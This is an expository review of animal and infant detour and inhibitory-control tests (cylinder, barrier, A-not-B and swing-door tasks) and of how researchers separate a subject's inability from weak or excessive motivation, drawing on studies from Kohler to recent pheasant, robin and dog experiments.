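# Detour and inhibitory-control tests: telling inability from lack of motivation

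## What a detour test is and what a failure could mean

In a detour test, something blocks the direct path to a goal, and the subject must take an indirect path to reach it. In one of the simplest versions, a hen sees a handful of grain through a wire fence only a few steps long and can get to the grain by going around the end. Many hens nevertheless run straight at the wire, run from side to side in front of it, and run at it again. Kohler (1925), in *The Mentality of Apes*, watched hens do this, and those that already knew the fence and most of the way around it did no better than the rest. When he shortened the detour while they were still pushing at the wire, one hen after another ran around the end, but a few kept running at the fence for a long time even when the detour was very short.

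A hen that never reaches the grain in a detour test may not have wanted it much, perhaps because it had eaten an hour before. It may also have been hungry but unable to find the way round, or unable to turn its back on food it could see. The result is the same in each case, and much of the work on detour tests is an effort to tell these explanations apart.

Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath counted at least 127 detour studies on at least 96 species in *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* (2017), including octopuses, jumping spiders, toads, turtles, chickens, dogs and monkeys. Psychologists have given similar problems to human infants.

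### The apparatus

In a barrier task, the subject walks, swims or reaches round a fence or a transparent wall. The barrier may be straight or shaped like a V, U or L. Some experimenters use glass or clear plastic, and others use mesh, which partly blocks the view.

The cylinder task is smaller and quicker to run. Food lies in a transparent tube, and the subject has to take it from an open end. If the subject reaches straight for the food and hits the wall of the tube, the experimenter scores an error. Most teams first let the subject practise on an opaque tube of the same shape. This opaque training gives the subject a chance to learn that food comes out at the ends before it can see the food through the side.

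A transparent box with one open side poses much the same problem, except that the experimenter can turn the box between trials so that the opening faces a new way each time. A subject that has only learned to reach to the left will then fail.

The swing-door task uses two doors side by side with food behind one of them. The doors open only when the subject pushes them forward, and a push on the door nearest the food knocks the food out of reach. The subject has to go through the other door and reach across. A subject that pushes the wrong door loses the food, whereas a subject that bumps into the wall of a cylinder can still move to the end and eat.

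In the A-not-B task, the experimenter hides food in one place, A, several times, usually under one of a few cups, and the subject finds it there each time. Then the experimenter moves the food to B while the subject watches. The task is named after the error of searching at A again. It isn't strictly a detour, since nothing blocks the way to B, but researchers group it with detour tests because the subject must also hold back the response that comes most readily, in this case one it has just learned.

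In *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025) reviewed 143 papers published since 2000. The cylinder task and its modifications were the most common, at 31.3% of the sample. Detours round fences and walls made up 17.6% and the A-not-B task 8.8%. Loyant and colleagues attribute the popularity of this family of tasks to its simplicity, since many species need little training before they can take part.

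Whether the subject can see the goal on its way matters as much as the shape of the obstacle. In the barrier, cylinder, box and swing-door setups just described, the goal normally stays in view throughout. In other experiments, the subject sees the goal at the start and then loses sight of it. Octopuses saw food behind a barrier, then entered an opaque corridor and had to choose between two openings at its far end, only one of which led to the food. They succeeded in about three trials out of four. Jumping spiders saw a goal on top of a pole that they could not reach by jumping, and had to climb down and choose between two routes with the goal out of sight. Chicks had to turn away from the goal and pick one of four compartments, two of which led to it.

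Kohler tried a simple version of the same idea. He took a chimpanzee named Sultan into a room, threw a banana out of a high window and closed the shutter. By the time Kohler turned round, Sultan was already going through the door and down the corridor, and Kohler found him outside, searching under the window. A dog in a similar room jumped once at the pane, paused, then turned and ran out through the door and round the house to the food.

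A subject that fails when the goal is out of sight may have forgotten where the goal was or picked the wrong route. Kabadayi and colleagues therefore regard such setups as better suited to studying working memory (holding something in mind for a short time) and route planning. Success can also have more than one explanation. When engineers built robots with no internal map and put them through the chicks' four-compartment test, 22 of 24 chose a compartment that led to the goal. The task can therefore be solved without any stored picture of where the goal lies, though chicks may still use one. Researchers who want to know whether an animal can hold back a direct reach generally keep the goal visible throughout, because visible food is hard to move away from.

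### What the first experimenters thought a detour showed

The test dates back at least to 1901, when Leonard Hobhouse, better known as a political theorist of the New Liberalism, published a book of animal experiments. In some, dogs could see their owner through a window but had to use the door of the house to reach him. According to *Much more than Köhler's 'Einsicht'*, a study of Hobhouse's place in the history of psychology, he presented his work in opposition to that of the American psychologist Edward Thorndike, and his tests of practical intelligence closely resembled those that later made Köhler famous.

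Thorndike used chicks and fish. *Animal Intelligence* (Thorndike, 1911) describes the fish procedure in enough detail to repeat it. The fish was a *Fundulus*, a small fish that avoids bright light. Thorndike shaded one end of an aquarium about four feet long, moved the fish gently to the sunny end, and put a partition with one opening across the tank. The fish swam against the partition, bumped along the bottom of it, and sometimes stopped or rose towards the surface. Sooner or later it happened to rise at the right-hand end, where the opening was, and swam through to the shade. After a day or so of six or eight rounds a day, it did little else but go to the right, rise and swim out. Thorndike took this as proof that a fish can learn to deal with a situation that its inborn nervous system does not specifically prepare it for.

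According to Kabadayi and colleagues, Thorndike and Hobhouse agreed that inborn mechanisms alone could not explain a successful detour, since an animal with nothing else to go on would head straight for what it saw. They disagreed about what else was involved. Thorndike's fish improved by dropping useless movements one after another, and he wrote of his work with cats and dogs that he had found no act that even seemed due to reasoning. Hobhouse credited animals with a little more. Lloyd Morgan's *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* quotes a passage by Hobhouse about bolts and similar devices, not detours. In it, Hobhouse grants that his animals knew a certain act brought a certain result but, with the possible exception of the monkeys, did not understand how or why.

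Wolfgang Köhler made most of his observations in 1914 at a research station for apes on Tenerife. He was looking for insight, by which he meant grasping a situation as a whole and then acting on it. He thought people speak of intelligence when the obvious course is blocked and a person or animal takes a roundabout one, and he built all his experiments on that principle, including the well-known ones with sticks and boxes. Going round an obstacle was the simplest case, but chimpanzees did it so easily that he learned little about them from it. They would go over trees, scaffolding or the underside of a wire roof, and he had to watch closely to stop them from using routes he had not planned.

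The plain case was more informative with dogs, hens and one small child. Kohler put a dog in a blind alley, facing the railing at its closed end, and set down food on the other side. The dog seemed to hesitate, then turned round and ran out of the alley and round the fence in one smooth curve. A girl of fifteen months, in a similar alley, first pushed at the partition towards the object she wanted, then looked slowly along the alley, laughed, and trotted round. The hens managed only detours that did not begin by leading away from the food. They often needed luck, zigzagging in front of the wire until they reached a spot from which the way round was short. Some then ran the rest in a single burst.

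He argued from this that a real solution is one continuous movement, often after a pause or a sudden turn, while a chance solution is a series of separate movements that happen to add up to the right path. He thought that no practised observer would confuse them. This criterion depends heavily on the observer's judgment, and many later experimenters have instead counted errors and recorded whether the animal succeeds at its first attempt.

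Kohler also had an objection to Thorndike's experiments that applies to any test of this kind. Thorndike had shut cats and dogs in cages that opened when the animal pulled or pressed some part of a mechanism, and often the animal could see only the end of the mechanism. Kohler argued that an animal cannot show insight into an arrangement it cannot see, so its failure does not prove that it lacks insight. In his own detour tests, he wanted the goal, the obstacle and the possible ways round to be in plain sight from the start, at least in the basic version.

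### Ability, motivation and inhibitory control

Hobhouse, Thorndike and Kohler mostly asked what a success shows. Interpreting a failure requires separating the subject's ability from its motivation.

Motivation is how strongly the subject wants the goal at the time of the test. It can change from one hour to the next, and it depends on the goal as well as the subject. A dog may want sausage a great deal and dry biscuit very little. Ability is everything else the subject needs to succeed. The subject must perceive the barrier as a barrier, which can be difficult if it is clear plastic, know or work out that there is a way round, be physically able to make the movement, and have inhibitory control.

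Inhibitory control is the ability to hold back a prepotent response, the action that a situation most strongly prompts, in favour of one that works better. Loyant and colleagues give the example of wolves stalking prey, which must delay their pounce until it has a good chance of success. In the cylinder task, the prepotent response is to try to reach straight through the wall for the visible food, and the subject needs inhibitory control to reach for the end of the tube instead.

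Because inhibitory control counts as part of ability, a healthy hen that knows the pen may still be unable to make the detour if the sight of the grain draws it to the wire so strongly that it cannot turn aside. People would ordinarily say that the hen "can" walk three steps to the left because its legs work, but the ability that matters for the test includes being able to turn away from the grain.

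Inhibitory control is also easy to confuse with self-control, in the sense of waiting for a better reward. In *The comparative science of “self-control”*, Beran (2015) tried to stop researchers from using the two terms interchangeably. He argued that a self-control task must offer at least two options that the subject knows about. The subject must prefer one of them, all else being equal, and getting that one must usually take longer, or sometimes more effort. The marshmallow test meets these conditions because a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. The cylinder task does not, because reaching for the wall of the tube brings no reward, not even a smaller, quicker one. Beran was responding to *The evolution of self-control*, which compared 36 species on the cylinder and A-not-B tasks. In his view, that study measured certain forms of behavioural inhibition, a broader category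 that includes self-control as one demanding kind.

The difference affects how to interpret a failure. A child who takes the single marshmallow may not think a second one is worth the wait, so the choice can express a preference. An animal that bumps its nose on a plastic tube had no lesser reward to choose, so its failure can't express that kind of preference, though it may still be only mildly interested in the food.

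### From a failed detour to a lack of interest

The everyday reading of a failed detour is that the subject did not care enough. Set out step by step, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A subject that strongly wanted the goal would take any way round that lay within its ability.
2. A way round lay within this subject's ability.
3. The subject did not take one.

Therefore the subject does not strongly want the goal.

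"Strongly" is needed because a subject that wants something only a little may not find it worth a long walk. "Ability" has the wide sense given above, so premise 2 means that the subject had working legs and an open path, perceived the obstacle for what it was, knew or could discover a way past it, and could hold back the direct approach long enough to take that route. The evidence on animals bears mostly on premise 2.

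## Why an animal that wants the food can still fail

According to the usual explanation of failed detours, premise 2 is false even for subjects that know the way round and want the food. The sight of the food sets off the prepotent response, a straight reach or run. This response is stronger than the subject's knowledge of the way round and comes sooner, so unless inhibitory control holds it back, the hand or beak hits the wall before the detour has begun. The food is still in view after the bump, so the subject may well reach again. Kabadayi and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between knowing and acting.

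The psychologist Adele Diamond, who has studied this problem since her doctoral research in the early 1980s, argues in *Insights from a Career at the Border of Developmental Psychology* (2025) that a child may know what to do, want to do it, and still be unable to. She thinks the child must also hold back any stronger response that competes with the right one, and that psychologists overlooked this step when they assumed that a child who knew the right response would make it. She thinks adults make a similar mistake when they call a young child wilful or difficult because the child's actions don't match the child's intentions.

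In the A-not-B task, an infant occasionally looks at B, where the toy now is, while reaching to A. Infants also reach to A when the covers are transparent and the toy stays in view, though less often than with opaque covers, so forgetting can't be the whole cause of the error.

Experiments with older children suggest that the stronger response comes to mind first. In the day-night task, a child must say "day" to a picture of the moon and stars and "night" to a picture of the sun. Four-year-olds got 56% right, which is about chance. When the tester chanted a short ditty after showing each card, which made the child wait a moment, they got 89% right. Diamond assumed that the children used the time to work out the answer. She then ran a joint experiment with Andrew Simpson, who disagreed, in which a guessing game kept the children busy during the wait. They did just as well. She concluded that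 Simpson was right and that the wrong answer comes to mind faster but fades by itself if the child has to wait.

### Clear walls and opaque walls

If seeing the food makes the detour harder, hiding the food and changing nothing else should help, and in many species it does. Kabadayi and colleagues cite studies in which cats, dogs, chickens, mice and human infants made better detours around opaque barriers than around nearly identical transparent ones, though they note a possible exception in a study by Osthaus and colleagues. Weak motivation explains this difference poorly, because the reward is the same in both conditions and seeing it should, if anything, make a subject more motivated.

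Juszczak and Miller (2016), in *Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers*, put mice in a shallow pool with a platform they could climb onto to escape the water. After six practice swims with nothing in the way, they set a V-shaped barrier directly in front of the platform. The barrier was clear for eleven mice, clear with painted white stripes for another eleven, and completely white for twelve. On each of the first six trials, the mice with the clear barrier spent significantly more time right in front of it than the mice with the white one, scratching at it or coming back to the same spot. The mice with the white barrier tended to swim off to the left or right from the start.

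The times the mice took to reach the platform were less consistent. On the first trial, the three groups did not differ. Over the rest of that day, the mice with the clear barrier were significantly slower than those with the striped one on three trials. The mice with the white barrier were not significantly faster than the clear group, and on the seventh trial they were slower than the striped group. So the clear wall did hold the mice in front of it, but a wall that hid the platform also slowed them, perhaps because they had less to guide them. The differences faded on the second day. After practice with any of the barriers, the mice got round the clear one easily.

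Very young infants reverse the usual pattern. Shinskey, Bogartz and Poirier (2000) cite several studies in which infants of 5 to 7 months retrieved objects more often from transparent cups, covers and screens than from opaque ones. The infants had to remove the obstacle, so reaching toward the toy was roughly the right movement and seeing the toy could only help. Shinskey and colleagues add that infants who fail with an opaque cover may not know the hidden object is still there. An opaque barrier is therefore a fair comparison only for subjects that can keep a hidden goal in mind.

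Chickens do worse at fences with vertical bars than at fences with horizontal ones, possibly because a bird walking along a fence sees the goal better between vertical bars. Herring gulls show the opposite pattern. Kabadayi and colleagues think the difference may come from how flying and ground-living birds perceive obstacles, in which case visibility is only part of the explanation.

### Distance to the goal

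If weak inhibitory control causes the failure, food close behind the wall should also be harder to turn away from than food further off. Juszczak and Miller recall that when Kohler put something a dog very much wanted directly behind a wire fence, the dog kept pushing at the wire and did not go round. Kohler blamed the nearness of the goal. According to Kabadayi and colleagues, later experimenters found that detours get easier with distance in chickens, toads, human infants and long-tailed macaques.

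In *Defying Food* (Junghans, Sterck and colleagues, 2016), macaques sat behind a Plexiglas screen and could get the food on the other side only through one of two holes at the sides. Junghans and colleagues started from the idea that an object readies the hand to take it only when it is within reach. If that is right, a monkey with food just beyond the screen has to hold back a movement that is already under way.

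For infants, the effect of distance seems to have a different cause. Diamond and Gilbert put a Lego brick in a transparent box with an open top. Infants of 7 months could take the brick from the middle of the box but failed when it stood against the front wall. The psychologist T. G. R. Bower had attributed similar failures to infants not understanding that two touching objects are separate. Diamond and Gilbert varied the position of the brick and found that touching made no difference. Infants succeeded when the hand could travel in a straight line and failed when it had to go over the wall and then change direction. They also failed when the gap between the brick and the wall was less than half the wall's height, and succeeded when the brick stood further back.

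The infants' errors were visible in how they reached. They often brushed the top edge of the wall while reaching over it. About 75% of the time they reflexively grasped the edge, and about 20% of the time they pulled the hand back. They then usually returned the hand to its starting point and tried again. Ten-month-olds aimed better, grasped the edge only 25% of the time and hardly ever pulled back.

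In the infants' box, a nearer toy required a harder movement, and a reflex interrupted that movement. Diamond counts the reflex as a failure of inhibition, but touching the edge of the box triggers it, and the sight of the toy may play no part. At a fence or screen, the attraction of nearby food is a better explanation for failure, because moving the food further back does not make it any easier to walk or reach around the barrier.

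### Infants, young monkeys and ravens

Diamond's main detour test for infants, which she calls object retrieval, uses a transparent box with one open side and a toy inside. She adapted it from Moll and Kuypers's experiment with monkeys and tested the same infants every two weeks from age 6 to 12 months.

At 7 months, infants got the toy if they looked at it through the open side before and during the reach. If the opening was on the left or right and the toy was deep inside, they saw it through a closed wall and failed. At around 8½ to 9 months, they solved this themselves by leaning awkwardly far over to look in through the opening, then reaching in with the arm on the far side of the body while still looking. By 12 months, they often reached straight to the opening without looking through it first.

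Some infants of 7½ to 8 months lifted the front edge of the box with both hands, which gave them a clear view of the toy and a straight path to it. But when they lowered one hand to take the toy, the other hand came down too, and the box fell shut. They did this again and again, which suggests that they wanted the toy. At about 11 months, infants could hold the box up with one hand and reach in with the other.

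Diamond (1991), in *Guidelines for the Study of Brain-Behavior Relationships During Development*, reports that infants improve between 7½ and 12 months, and that infant rhesus monkeys show the same progression between 1½ and 4 months. For part of this period, both do better with an opaque box than with an otherwise identical transparent one. The exact ages depend somewhat on practice, since infants Diamond tested every two weeks succeeded two to four weeks earlier than infants without repeated testing.

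*The Development of Motor Self-Regulation in Ravens* reports weekly tests of four raven chicks on an opaque cylinder, a mesh barrier and a transparent cylinder. The chicks first scored 100% on the opaque cylinder and the mesh barrier at an average of 7.5 weeks. They took until an average of 9.75 weeks on the transparent cylinder, and none managed it before week 9. For about two weeks, the chicks could take food from the end of a tube as long as they could not see the food through its side. The sample was small, but the ages at first success varied little within each task.

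### What brain lesions add

Infants change in many ways between 6 and 12 months, so age alone cannot show which change matters. Diamond suspected that the important change was in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain's outer layer, which matures slowly and which researchers link to the control of action. If she was right, adult monkeys with damage there should make the same mistakes as infants.

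Monkeys with lesions of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the upper outer part of the prefrontal cortex, fail at the box in the same way as infants and resort to the same awkward reach. To see whether other brain damage has this effect, Diamond, Zola-Morgan and Squire (1989), in *Successful Performance by Monkeys With Lesions of the Hippocampal Formation*, tested three monkeys with damage to the hippocampus, a structure needed for memory. Each monkey had 21 trials a day with a transparent box 7 cm across, whose opening faced the front, the left or the right. A trial ended when the monkey got the food or made no attempt for 30 seconds, and testing continued until the monkey took the food within 3 seconds on every trial of a session. All three monkeys met this criterion by the third day, as did two undamaged monkeys. Prefrontal monkeys in an earlier study took four or five days. The groups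 were small, and the prefrontal monkeys belonged to a different species of macaque, although undamaged animals of the two species performed about equally well.

The same monkeys did the A-not-B task, which separates the explanations more clearly. With a delay of 2 to 5 seconds between hiding and reaching, monkeys with prefrontal damage chose correctly 83% of the time when the food stayed where they had just found it, but only 49% of the time when it had moved to the other side. Monkeys with hippocampal damage scored about 95% in both cases. An animal that had lost interest in the food should do badly on both kinds of trial, but the monkeys with prefrontal damage did badly mainly when they had to give up a response that had just been rewarded.

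On the box task, monkeys with damage to the parietal cortex, which helps guide movements in space, at first misjudged the reach around the edge of the opening, but they made none of the errors typical of infants. Diamond (2001) reports that a toxin that lowers dopamine in the prefrontal cortex impairs performance on the same task. The toxin also lowers dopamine in the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain, but lesions of the striatum leave performance intact.

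Wallis and colleagues (2001), in *Dissociable contributions of the orbitofrontal and lateral prefrontal cortex of the marmoset*, found that prefrontal damage can cause at least two different problems. They damaged either the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the prefrontal region, or the lateral prefrontal cortex, on its side, and tested the marmosets with food in a transparent box. In the first experiment, the marmosets had no experience of the task. Those with orbitofrontal damage kept reaching straight for the food, while those with lateral damage learned the detour without difficulty. In the second experiment, the marmosets first trained extensively with an opaque box. When the box became transparent, those with orbitofrontal damage resisted reaching straight for the food, but those with lateral damage had trouble transferring the efficient detour they had learned.

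The second experiment complicates the inhibitory-control account. Monkeys with lateral damage had learned the way round the box, and the first experiment showed that they could hold back a direct reach, but they failed to apply what they had learned when the box looked different. An experimenter who saw only this failure would probably have blamed weak inhibition, because training with an opaque box is supposed to guarantee that the subject knows the solution.

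Wallis and colleagues mention no separate check in their abstract that the lesioned monkeys still wanted the food. The results make a loss of interest unlikely, since the orbitofrontal monkeys' mistake was to reach for the food, and monkeys with each kind of damage did well in one of the two experiments. However, the results do not rule out that a lesion made the food more attractive, which would also produce more direct reaches. Only an independent measure of appetite could distinguish this from weaker control.

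### Clumsy reaching and invisible walls

Some developmental psychologists doubt that inhibition is the right word for what infants lack. Diamond's experiment with the Lego brick partly supports them, and she herself says that motor skill is often what holds infants back. According to Kabadayi and colleagues, Bojczyk and Corbetta stress that a transparent wall creates a conflict between sight and touch. Infants see an open path but feel something solid, and they need experience to reconcile the two. Lockman and Adams, and Thelen and colleagues, hold that infants learn what a barrier allows by acting on it, and that their errors are more than a reaction to a visible toy. Lockman and Adams found, for example, that children had more difficulty walking round a transparent barrier than reaching round one, a difference that the pull of a visible goal does not obviously explain on its own.

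This dispute matters less for judging whether failure shows a lack of interest than it does for developmental psychology. Whichever account is right, the infant lacks an ability and may still want the toy very much.

The accounts make different predictions. An opaque box of the same shape demands the same movement as a clear one, so an infant that succeeds with the opaque box and fails with the clear one cannot simply be too clumsy. The two-week gap in the ravens is evidence against pure clumsiness for the same reason. It is consistent with a conflict between sight and touch, because only the clear wall creates that conflict.

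Mesh is more useful here because the subject can see both the food and the barrier. A subject that has trouble holding back should still get stuck in front of mesh, while one that fails only because it can't see a clear barrier should find mesh easy. Kohler's hens ran at a wire fence they could see, which favours trouble holding back. The ravens mastered mesh as early as the opaque cylinder, which favours trouble seeing the barrier, although the mesh was a separate barrier and not a tube of the same shape. The mice are perhaps the most suggestive case. Those with the striped barrier headed towards the platform about as directly as those with the clear one, so the platform seems to have attracted both groups, but the striped group spent much less time stuck in front of the wall. The stripes may have helped by making the wall visible, but they also covered half of it and so may have weakened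 the pull of the platform.

A cleaner test is to give subjects experience with clear plastic beforehand, without teaching them any detour, and then see which errors remain, since those are harder to blame on a misperceived wall. Kabadayi and colleagues recommend that studies of inhibition give subjects this experience first. A forced pause before the reach would also help separate the accounts, since waiting should help a subject whose first impulse is the problem but do little for one that misperceives the wall or cannot make the movement. Diamond cites a study in which preschool children did better at opening a box when they had to wait a few moments before acting. That fits the inhibitory account, at least for children well past the age at which infants struggle with the transparent box.

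## How motivation affects the result

A subject that barely wants the food may never approach the apparatus, and one that wants it very much may go straight to the barrier and stay there. Both fail the test. When people ask whether motivation caused a failure, they usually consider only weak motivation, because they assume that a subject is more likely to go around the barrier the more it wants the food.

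Strong motivation also makes motivation and ability harder to separate. A subject needs more inhibitory control when the prepotent response is stronger, and hunger may strengthen that response. A hen that can turn away from grain after a meal may be unable to do so after a day without food.

### Hull's model

Clark Hull, an American psychologist, explained behaviour through learned links between stimuli and responses. According to Kabadayi and colleagues, he accounted for detours by giving each path an excitatory potential, which is roughly the strength of the animal's tendency to take it. The direct path starts with the higher potential. Each failed attempt and each bump against the barrier lowers that potential, and the animal goes round once the detour's potential is higher.

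Suppose, using invented numbers, that the direct tendency has a strength of 10, the detour has a strength of 6, and each bump takes 1.5 off the direct tendency. The direct tendency is 7 after two bumps and 5.5 after three, so the animal goes round after the third. Now suppose that greater hunger doubles both tendencies, to 20 and 12, while a bump still takes off 1.5. After five bumps the direct tendency is 12.5, which is still stronger than the detour, so the animal goes round only after a sixth. The hungrier animal therefore makes twice as many errors.

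The number of bumps depends on the gap between the two tendencies divided by the amount that each bump removes. Doubling both tendencies doubles the gap from 4 to 8. This resembles Hull's later general theory, in which a drive such as hunger multiplies learned tendencies. But if hunger added the same amount to both tendencies, the gap would stay at 4 and three bumps would still be enough. Three would also be enough if hunger doubled the effect of each failure along with the gap, so that a bump removed 3 instead of 1.5. So the model predicts that hungry animals make more errors only if we assume that hunger increases the gap by a larger factor than it increases the effect of each failure.

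The illustration can also cover weak motivation if we add to the model a rule that the animal acts on a tendency only when its strength is at least 4.

| Motivation | Direct tendency | Detour tendency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of normal | 2.5 | 1.5 | Never approaches |
| Half of normal | 5 | 3 | Bumps once, then leaves |
| Normal | 10 | 6 | Goes round after 3 bumps |
| Double | 20 | 12 | Goes round after 6 bumps |

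If the experimenter ends the trial after five bumps, only the animal with normal motivation gets the food. The other three fail, although they know the way round just as well.

Hull's model fits animals that improve gradually, and Kabadayi and colleagues cite many studies showing this pattern. It fits less well with animals that improve abruptly after their first success, or with species that do well from the first few trials. Kabadayi and colleagues also describe how an animal could first succeed by chance. After bumping into the barrier several times, the frustrated animal gives up and walks away, happens to reach the end of the barrier, and from there follows the sight, sound or smell of the goal. An animal that gives up sooner could then solve the problem sooner, provided it still wants the food when it reaches the end.

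### Pheasants and the sealed dish

If strong motivation makes the direct response harder to hold back, more motivated animals should make more errors at a transparent wall. Van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018) tested this prediction in pheasants in *Do detour tasks provide accurate assays of inhibitory control?* They hatched 200 chicks in incubators and raised them in the same conditions from the first day, so that differences in age and upbringing would not affect the results. They analysed the 81 birds that took part in every trial.

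Each bird did both a barrier task and a cylinder task, in an order that varied between birds. For each task, it had four training trials with an opaque apparatus and, the next day, three trials with a transparent one. In every trial, one mealworm lay in the open in front of the apparatus and another lay behind the barrier or inside the cylinder. The researchers timed how long a bird took to eat the worm in front to check its appetite and whether the apparatus frightened it. They counted each peck at the transparent wall as an error.

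Persistence was measured by giving the birds a clear, sealed dish with about 70 mealworms inside and counting their pecks for one minute, once in the morning and once in the afternoon. The birds pecked an average of 50 times in the morning (range 0 to 110) and 14 times in the afternoon. Birds that pecked more in the morning also tended to peck more in the afternoon.

Birds that pecked more at the dish also pecked more at the wall on their first transparent trial (p = 0.003), but these birds did not take longer to reach the worm behind it (p = 0.42). They seem to have pecked more in about the same time, so the error count may partly reflect how vigorously a bird pecks.

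Birds that had already done one of the two tasks made fewer errors on their first transparent trial of the other (p = 0.0001) and got the food sooner. They also took the free worm faster, so part of the improvement may have come from being more at ease in the test arena.

Pecking at a sealed dish may itself be a failure of inhibition, so its link with errors on the cylinder doesn't establish that hungry birds make more errors. In both tests the bird sees mealworms through a clear surface and pecks at them without success, and a bird that is bad at stopping will score high on both, however hungry it is. The link would then show only that birds that peck at clear plastic in one test do so in the other. Unlike the cylinder, the dish has no open end, so the bird can't get the food another way and its only better option is to stop. Under the definition of inhibitory control used here, this makes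 the dish a less clear test of inhibition, but it still doesn't measure hunger alone.

According to *Dogs and wolves do not differ in their inhibitory control abilities*, early researchers thought wolves had weaker inhibitory control than dogs, partly because wolves struggled more when people held them back from food. The wolves may have struggled because they could not restrain themselves, or because they wanted the food and were frustrated at not getting it.

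The free worm was a more independent measure of appetite, and birds that persisted at the dish were no quicker to take it (p = 0.25). This is only weak evidence against hunger as the explanation, because almost any appetite is enough to make a bird eat a worm lying in front of it, so fairly hungry and very hungry birds would behave alike. The times varied little between birds, and a bird's time on one task did not predict its time on the other.

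Van Horik and colleagues write in their abstract that detour scores may reveal more about experience or motivation to get food than about inhibitory control. In the discussion, however, they say that differences in food motivation probably do not explain their findings, since errors were unrelated to sex, body condition or how long the birds took to eat the free worm. They still allow that birds highly motivated for food may have found it harder to hold back.

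A second analysis of pheasants from the same year gives weaker evidence for the link. In van Horik, Beardsworth and colleagues (2019), *Unpredictable environments enhance inhibitory control in pheasants*, each of 117 birds contributed one transparent trial on either the barrier or the cylinder. Birds that pecked more at the dish again tended to make more errors, but the link was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113). Unlike the earlier analysis, this one accounted for how the birds were raised. In half of the pens, the researchers moved the partitions every day, and birds from those pens pecked the transparent wall an average of 22 times, against 39 for the others. Males from the unchanging pens were also the most persistent at the dish. Upbringing may therefore explain some of the original link between pecking at the dish and making errors.

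### Who gets left out

The 2018 pheasant study excluded 119 of the 200 birds because they did not take part in every trial. The 2019 paper, which puts the number hatched at 179, gives fuller reasons. Van Horik and colleagues excluded birds that did not take the free worm, peck towards the apparatus, or get the worm from behind the transparent obstacle. They considered these birds too neophobic (afraid of new things) to give an accurate measure of inhibitory control.

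These behaviours may be due to fear, but a bird that ignores a free worm may also not be hungry, so the rule removes many cases of weak motivation. It could also remove cases of strong motivation, since a bird that pecked at the wall until time ran out never got the worm. It is unclear from the rule's wording whether it covered birds that walked straight round the wall without pecking at it.

Some rule of this kind is useful because, when errors are the measure, an unmotivated bird that stands in a corner makes none and appears to have excellent inhibitory control. Van Horik and colleagues considered a milder version of this problem for birds from the pens with moving partitions. Those birds were less persistent, so they may have appeared to have better control simply because they stopped pecking sooner. The researchers thought this unlikely because persistence was a poor predictor of errors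 among birds raised in the same conditions.

*Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits* included only birds that completed at least three of four training sessions and got the food in the test. Analyses with inclusion rules like these can still detect the effects of strong motivation, but they have few or no subjects left that could show the effects of weak motivation.

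### Hunger and body condition

Few of these studies make animals hungry on purpose. A common substitute is body condition, an index of how heavy an animal is for its size. The reasoning, given in *Response learning confounds assays of inhibitory control on detour tasks*, a later pheasant experiment, is that birds in poor condition are more motivated by food.

In *Designing smart tests for bird brains* (Thinking Behaviour, 2016), a short account of her study of wild North Island robins in New Zealand, the ecologist Rachael Shaw reports that, as expected, hungry robins did worse than well-fed ones and were more likely to keep pecking at the food through a transparent barrier. Van Horik and colleagues describe the same result in terms of body condition. A thin bird may be hungrier, but it may also be ill or weak, so a difference in body condition alone isn't enough to distinguish hunger from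 illness or weakness.

Later work on the same species did not reproduce the finding. In *Repeatability and heritability of inhibitory control performance in wild toutouwai* (the Māori name for the robin), McCallum and Shaw (2023) found that body condition, boldness and prior experience had no influence on performance in a detour task or in a task where the birds had to reverse a learned choice. Individual birds performed moderately consistently from one year to the next, so the tasks measured something stable about them. This would not be expected if the scores depended mostly on how hungry the birds were that day.

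Pheasants showed no effect of body condition either, but this is weak evidence about hunger because Van Horik and colleagues weighed the birds at 70 days old, about two weeks after the first transparent test. In the 2019 analysis, body condition was also unrelated to how quickly a bird took the free worm, and only weakly related, if at all, to persistence at the dish. These measures evidently do not all reflect the same motivation.

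Soravia, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, studied wild southern pied babblers in the Kalahari and weighed each bird within the four hours before a test. They also recorded how much food it found per minute of foraging, how quickly it approached the task, and how soon it came back for another trial. None of these measures explained the birds' scores. However, the scores combined the detour task with two learning tasks, so an effect on the detour task alone could have gone unnoticed. All the birds had also interacted with the task and eaten the reward, which left weakly motivated birds out of the sample.

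Soravia and colleagues scored the detour task in a way meant to reduce the influence of persistence. They counted how many trials a bird needed before it made six detours in a row without pecking the barrier. A bird that pecks the barrier thirty times in one trial scores no worse on that trial than a bird that pecks it once. This stops pecking vigour within a trial from affecting the score, but a bird with a very strong urge to go straight for the food will still peck the barrier and take longer to reach six clean detours.

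In a 1945 experiment, Herbert Birch gave young chimpanzees problems to solve with sticks and strings after different lengths of time without food. When they had eaten recently, they were easily distracted. When they were very hungry, they fixed on the food and neglected other things they needed to solve the problem, and they often had tantrums when an attempt failed. They did best at intermediate levels of hunger. The errors of the hungriest animals resemble those of a hen trying to reach food through a wire fence, although Birch's problems were not detour tests.

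Ebel and Call (2018), in *The interplay of prior experience and motivation*, describe another experiment that Birch published that year. Most of the chimpanzees at first failed to rake in food with a hoe, then succeeded after a period of playing freely with sticks. Low motivation is a poor explanation for the first failures, because the animals gained experience in between.

### Arousal in dogs

Psychologists often expect performance on a complex task to rise with arousal up to a point and then fall, as the modern form of the Yerkes–Dodson law holds. Bray, MacLean and Hare (2015) tested this prediction in *Increasing arousal enhances inhibitory control in calm but not excitable dogs*, using 30 pet dogs and 76 assistance dogs in training, which breeders and trainers select for calmness.

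The barrier was a V of transparent shower curtains, with an experimenter crouching behind it and holding a treat. A handler first led each dog all the way round to familiarise it with the route. The dog then had five trials in which the experimenter called it in a low, flat voice and five in which she called in a high, excited voice and waved the treat. The order varied between dogs. Each trial received a score from 0 to 3, with higher scores being worse: one point if the dog touched the curtain, one if it first headed for the front, and up to one for time.

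Assistance dogs did better when the experimenter called excitedly, and pet dogs did worse. All three components of the score showed the same pattern. The press release *Stress 'sweet spot' differs for mellow vs. hyper* (2015) quotes Bray on one pet dog that showed it knew the way round by solving the first five trials quickly, but could not work it out once the excited trials began.

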